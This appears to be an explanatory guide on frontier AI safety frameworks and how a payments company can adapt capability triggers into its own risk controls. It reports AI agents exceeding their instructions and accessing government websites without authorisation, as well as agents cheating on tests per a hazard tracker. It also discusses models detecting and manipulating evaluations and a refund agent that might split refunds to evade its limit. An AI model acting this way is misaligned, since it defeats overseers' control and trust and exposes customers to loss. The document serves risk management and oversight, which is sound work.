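ISO 31000 and COSO ERM both allow for such tests, so companies that skip them are responsible for the omission. But a stress test covers only events that somebody has imagined, and capability jumps are hard to imagine accurately. Even AISI's staff, who study them professionally, expected Zero Energy to hold for longer than it did. This limitation matters less if a company works backwards from the loss, because the daily comparison of payments would limit a diversion by any method, including one nobody has thought of.

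People may also have reasons to keep the scenarios mild. In a 2009 speech, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England recalled bankers explaining why their stress tests had been weak before the financial crisis. They said nobody had an incentive to run a severe test, because in a shock that bad they would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway. The example company's head of engineering is in a similar position if he chooses the scenario for his own code agent. The board's risk committee could choose it instead and ask the partner bank, which would bear part of the loss, whether it is severe enough.

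## Capability triggers, and how an ordinary company can use them

ISO 31000 and COSO ERM leave each company to decide when a change in the outside world is big enough to act on, and a company that debates this afresh each time will often act late. A trigger settles the question in advance by specifying which event requires action, what the action is, who takes it and how soon. AI developers have used triggers since 2023 to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A payments firm can use the same method, but it will need to write its own triggers because the developers' mostly concern weapons and training runs.

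### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities require specific safeguards or a halt. The developer identifies a way a model could cause severe harm, then works out what the model would have to be able to do to cause it. That level of ability is the capability threshold, and the developer tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add the matching safeguards before going further. Under the strictest frameworks, a developer that can't add them must stop.

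One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is reached when a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The matching safeguards include filters on the model's answers, checks on who may use the model without those filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and tighter security against theft of the model.

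The tests need to give warning before a model reaches the threshold, because models can improve between tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety buffer large enough that a model trained with six times as much effective computing power would still fall short of the threshold. Anthropic dropped the fixed figure in 2024 because it could not confidently predict the size of such a buffer with its methods.

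A capability threshold doesn't always require a company to stop development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. All 12 explain how the company can update its policy, but only eight include conditions for halting development.

### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more than a year older than Anthropic's framework and covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. In April the company added lower "tracked" levels in some areas, according to a post it has since updated (Google DeepMind, 2025).

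| | Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Four: known types of chemical or biological weapon; new types; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas | Critical levels in each area, with lower tracked levels in some |
| What follows | Planned safeguards and a published risk analysis; a required delay only in certain competitive situations | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | A documented safety case before broad release |
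| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, on the advice of an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| Changes to the rules | The same two people propose them and the board approves; Anthropic publishes a list of changes | A rewrite has been under way since August 2026 | Four versions since May 2024, the latest without a press release |

The description of OpenAI's decision process comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, and that of Google's from ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party summary. At OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, insiders decide whether a model has reached a capability trigger. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in who sits on the board, must approve a risk report if the report's case for going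 ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing. Google's arrangements are harder to judge. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but finds the new governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers hacking, the ability that matters most to the example company. Anthropic restricted its strongest hacking models in 2026 even without such a threshold, but a customer who watched only for formal thresholds would have had no warning from its threshold policy.

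The companies also disagree about manipulation. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation five months later. Both had access to much the same research, so a developer's choice of thresholds partly reflects what it thinks it can usefully test and control.

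### Anthropic's retreat from a firm promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its policy replaced this commitment with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the second list if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models.

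Anthropic will still delay development in some circumstances. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse. If some of those competitors lack strong safety measures, which seems most likely, neither requirement applies, though Anthropic may still choose to pause.

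GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about these constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. This is probably right for a customer, who can plan around a modest promise but not one the company drops when it becomes hard to keep. It is less reassuring for everyone else, because the old promise was meant to hold in exactly those circumstances.

### How the triggers worked in 2026

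On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later. The Critical rating therefore required more safeguards but did not block release. The announcement gave any company that read it almost four weeks to speed up its security fixes before the release. AISI's December tests supported the rating.

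OpenAI, by contrast, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause was the company's second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI had disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour.

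An incident, rather than a test score, seems to have caused the September pause. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed a model's ability to bypass safety mechanisms among its "research categories", for which the company was still working out threats and tests. The framework was therefore least developed in the area that led OpenAI to pause. Any company that borrows the method should have triggers for incidents as well as for new model capabilities.

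According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The example company's last drill took six minutes. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants, but OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration for now.

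Anthropic took the opposite position in August, after OpenAI's first pause. It argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic was delaying one of its own training runs.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress

A model meets Anthropic's automated research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

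"Twice the rate" means two normal years of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, which multiplies effective scale by 3 × 3 = 9. At twice the rate, effective scale would multiply by 9 × 9 = 81 in a year, not 18. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve this.

The definition has been hard to settle. In February, Anthropic admitted that concluding its newest model did not meet an earlier version required more subjective judgement than it would like. It revised the wording later that month, in April and again in July. The July version excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows because of something else.

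On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). According to a document dated the day before, Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was described as uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction.

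Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to halt. Its policy calls for better security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, stronger internal attacks on its safeguards, and outside review of its findings. It requires full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Because Anthropic did not base its determination on a current model, it is unclear whether that requirement already applies.

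### What a six-week delay buys

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) does not attribute the decision to any particular incident. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which matters more to customers than the training delay.

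Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. By the median estimate, about 94% of the delay disappears, mainly because other research continues and its improvements can go into the postponed model when training starts.

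A second measure may do more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it in research to improve later models. The company calls this an experiment. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout a rapid acceleration, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also use the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's.

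Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The gap between that and Anthropic's own 14 days has drawn criticism, the sharpest of it in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Häggström thinks developers need to stop altogether. The modelling supports his point that the measures gain little time, but it doesn't measure what Anthropic does with that time. Six weeks could be worthwhile if Anthropic uses them to close a serious security hole before training begins.

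The example company can infer very little from a paused training run at its supplier about when attackers will have better tools, so it shouldn't postpone its own preparations.

### Joining thresholds to ordinary risk management

Developers often set thresholds without saying how much risk is acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, tries to fix this by adapting methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity. It then models the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, and uses this model to choose two kinds of indicator.

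A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a hacking test, measures the danger. A key control indicator, such as how many misuse attempts the model's filters block, measures the protection. Campos and colleagues pair the two, so that if the risk indicator passes a set level, the control indicator must reach a matching level chosen to keep the remaining risk within the tolerance. They want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, when there is less pressure to release the model.

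The example company could write such a pair for its own security: if any model breaks into a hardened test network, engineers must install at least 95% of critical fixes within 24 hours. The percentage and deadline give an internal auditor something to check, which an instruction to "patch faster" would not.

It is difficult to link the indicator to a risk tolerance. To show that 95% is enough and 90% isn't, someone has to estimate how often attackers would exploit an unfixed flaw and what they would take. Past records are a poor guide to both after a jump in capability. The pairing is still useful without these estimates, as long as the company describes the 95% as a judgement it will revise.

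### What California and the EU add

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its most extensive duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and governs its internal use of models. It must also explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice.

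This last duty is the closest legal link between the developers' thresholds and the standards an ordinary company uses, but it only requires an explanation, so a developer can meet it without being certified to any standard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its approach as "informed by" ISO 42001 and the NIST framework, among other sources, so a customer still has to ask which parts OpenAI follows.

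SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

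The safety and security chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice goes further on method. It applies to signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. They must define risk tiers in measurable terms, including at least one that the model has not reached, and estimate when it will reach that tier. They must also include a safety margin and not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable under their own criteria. The code requires them to consider harmful manipulation as well as weapons, hacking and loss of control, so a signatory can't drop manipulation altogether by leaving it out of its voluntary policy. Signing is optional, but companies covered by the EU AI Act must meet its underlying duties whether or not they sign.

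Customers can easily read the wrong document, because a developer's better-known policy may contain promises that the developer has no legal duty to keep. OpenAI (2026) presents its Frontier Governance Framework as the public account of how it meets these laws, and uses the Preparedness Framework to describe its wider practices. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents.

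The laws also cover far larger harms than most companies need to worry about. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a single incident, involving certain kinds of misuse or loss of control, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A $200 million theft would destroy the example company without meeting either definition.

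### A trigger table for the example company

The company therefore needs its own list. It should be short enough for the people named in it to remember.

| Event | Source | Action | Deadline | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into a test network that defeated earlier models, or a developer can't rule out its top level of hacking ability | AISI reports and developers' notices, checked every Monday | Install critical fixes within 24 hours, not seven days. Rescore every weakness rated as too hard to exploit | New rule within two working days; scores within five | Head of engineering |
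| The model is withdrawn, or is unavailable for an hour | Automatic alarm; supplier's notice | Staff take over refunds and start the fallback. No code goes live without an engineer's review | Staff within an hour; fallback within two days | Head of operations |
| Someone proposes a higher refund limit, a new tool or access to another system for an agent | Change request, without which the payment system refuses the change | New risk and impact assessments; 300 attempted frauds; an executive's approval | Before the change takes effect | Risk manager |
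| The developer announces a new version of the model | Supplier's notice | Keep the old version until the new one passes its tests | Assessment within five working days | Head of operations |
| The model or its fallback cheats in more than 5% of runs in an outside test | Gray Swan's tracker | A person approves every refund until the company's own tests justify less | Before purchase; within five working days of a new result | Head of operations |
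| The developer weakens its safety policy, or halts work because of a model's behaviour | Developer's policy page and notices | Ask whether the model in use is affected. Tell the board committee if no answer comes | Ask within two working days; report after ten | Risk manager |

The trigger in the first row would have fired in April, when Mythos Preview finished AISI's smaller network. The company would have had six months to practise fast repairs before the emergency PHP fixes of 21 October. Under the old seven-day rule, its servers could have stayed open to attack until 28 October, two days after a researcher confirmed successful attacks on his decoys. Under the new rule, they would have been patched by 22 October. The new rule would not have stopped attacks made before the fixes existed, so the head of engineering also needs permission to take a server offline.

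The third row concerns the agent's authority, not its capability. If the refund limit rose from $100 to $1,000, the same mistake by the same model could cost ten times as much. The risk manager owns this row because the head of service would benefit from a faster agent and might treat the change as routine.

The emergency measures set off by each trigger also need an end point, or they will pile up until staff start to ignore them. The company could keep the 24-hour rule until the board's committee votes to relax it, and let the head of operations end the other measures once the listed action is complete.

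### Cheating rates as a buying indicator

The 5% limit in the fifth row comes from results that the security startup Gray Swan published in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
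| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A refund agent that cheats might close a case without checking the order, or split a refund to get round its limit. The rates do not predict how often this would happen, because Gray Swan's scenarios are tests of misbehaviour and an ordinary refund may offer little reason to cheat. A rate of 0.8% therefore does not mean that an agent handling 500 refunds a day would cheat four times a day. The ranking is more useful than the figures, because a buyer can demand much more evidence from a supplier whose rate is 50% than from one whose rate is 1%.

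Google's two results differ by a factor of nearly eight, so a buyer should check the specific model, and any fallback model, rather than rely on the brand. A company that chose a model with a low cheating rate could switch to a cheaper one during an outage, when its staff are busiest, and leave its refunds to an agent that cheats in most test runs.

A model with a low cheating rate can still be dangerous in other ways. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, but it also broke into AISI's hardest network in every attempt. These results belong in separate register entries, because the cheating rate concerns what the example company's own agent might do, while the break-ins concern what a criminal might do with a similar model. The 5% threshold is a judgement, and the company should replace it once its own tests show what matters for refunds.

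### Where the triggers fit

The company doesn't need a separate management system for these rows. For each one, it can use a clause of ISO/IEC 42001 and an existing entry in its risk register.

| Trigger | ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk register |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking result | Clause 4.1, context; Clause 8.2, risk assessment | Likelihood of attacks by others using AI |
| Loss of the model | Control A.10.3, suppliers; the company's own fallback control | Response to losing an AI supplier |
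| More authority for an agent | Clause 6.3, planned changes; Clauses 8.2 and 8.4, assessments | Impact of an agent exceeding its authority |
| New model version | Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 | Every rating based on the old version |
| Cheating rate | Control A.10.3; Clause 8.2 | Early indicator for an agent exceeding its authority |
| Policy change or halt at the developer | Clause 4.1; control A.10.3 | Early indicator for supplier and agent risks |

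The company can list the whole table as a control of its own in its statement of applicability, and its internal auditors would then check the deadlines.

### When a test misses the ability

A capability threshold only works if tests can detect when a model has crossed it. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that it had finished one set of tests three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts. Anthropic judged it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated the model's abilities as a result.

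A single test can miss a capability that repeated attempts would reveal. Suppose a model succeeds at a break-in 5% of the time. A tester who tries once will probably see a failure, but an attacker who can try 50 times, and can tell which attempt worked, has a 92% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. Models may also detect that they are being tested, and Anthropic's policy accounts for the possibility that AI will be increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

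This objection is strongest against anyone who treats a clean result as permission to loosen controls. In its table, the example company therefore uses outside results only to tighten them. The daily cap on refunds, for example, stays in place however well a new model scores.

### When the developer moves the threshold

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. A critic could reasonably question how much a threshold constrains a company that can rewrite it.

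Some changes have good reasons. In 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for AI that can copy itself and operate independently into a checkpoint for further testing, because it had concluded that the original level did not justify the next set of safeguards. Only four months after revising its automated research threshold, the company announced that it had met it, which suggests that it wasn't simply revising the threshold to avoid reaching it. But a threshold rewritten three times in a year isn't a stable basis for another company's plans.

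The example company can base its triggers on events, such as a break-in at a test network, so that they still work if a developer changes its labels. If its first row mentioned only OpenAI's "Critical" level, the rewrite OpenAI began in August could disable the trigger without anyone at the company noticing. The label can still serve as a second, earlier source.

### What a buyer can't see

Developers decide much of what their customers know about their models. Under its policy, Anthropic has up to 30 days to publish an analysis after it identifies a significantly riskier internal model, and it can redact that analysis. Even METR, with staff working inside Anthropic, could publish only part of its evidence. A mid-sized payments firm is unlikely to negotiate better disclosure terms, but it should still ask for a contract that requires notice of new versions.

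The table depends less on disclosure than it may appear to. The company can detect an outage and control its agents' authority without the developer's help. Gray Swan can test models that are on sale. AISI's evidence is less certain to be available, because AISI needs a developer's cooperation to test a model with its safeguards off. The last row doesn't work at all if the developer discloses nothing.

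A buyer can do more about silent changes to a model than about the other gaps. The example company could run the same 50 refund cases through its agent every night. If the agent normally gets one wrong, five or more errors in a night would happen by chance about once a year. The head of operations could treat that many errors as a sign of a new model version, whatever the developer has announced, and lower the refund cap before the shops open.
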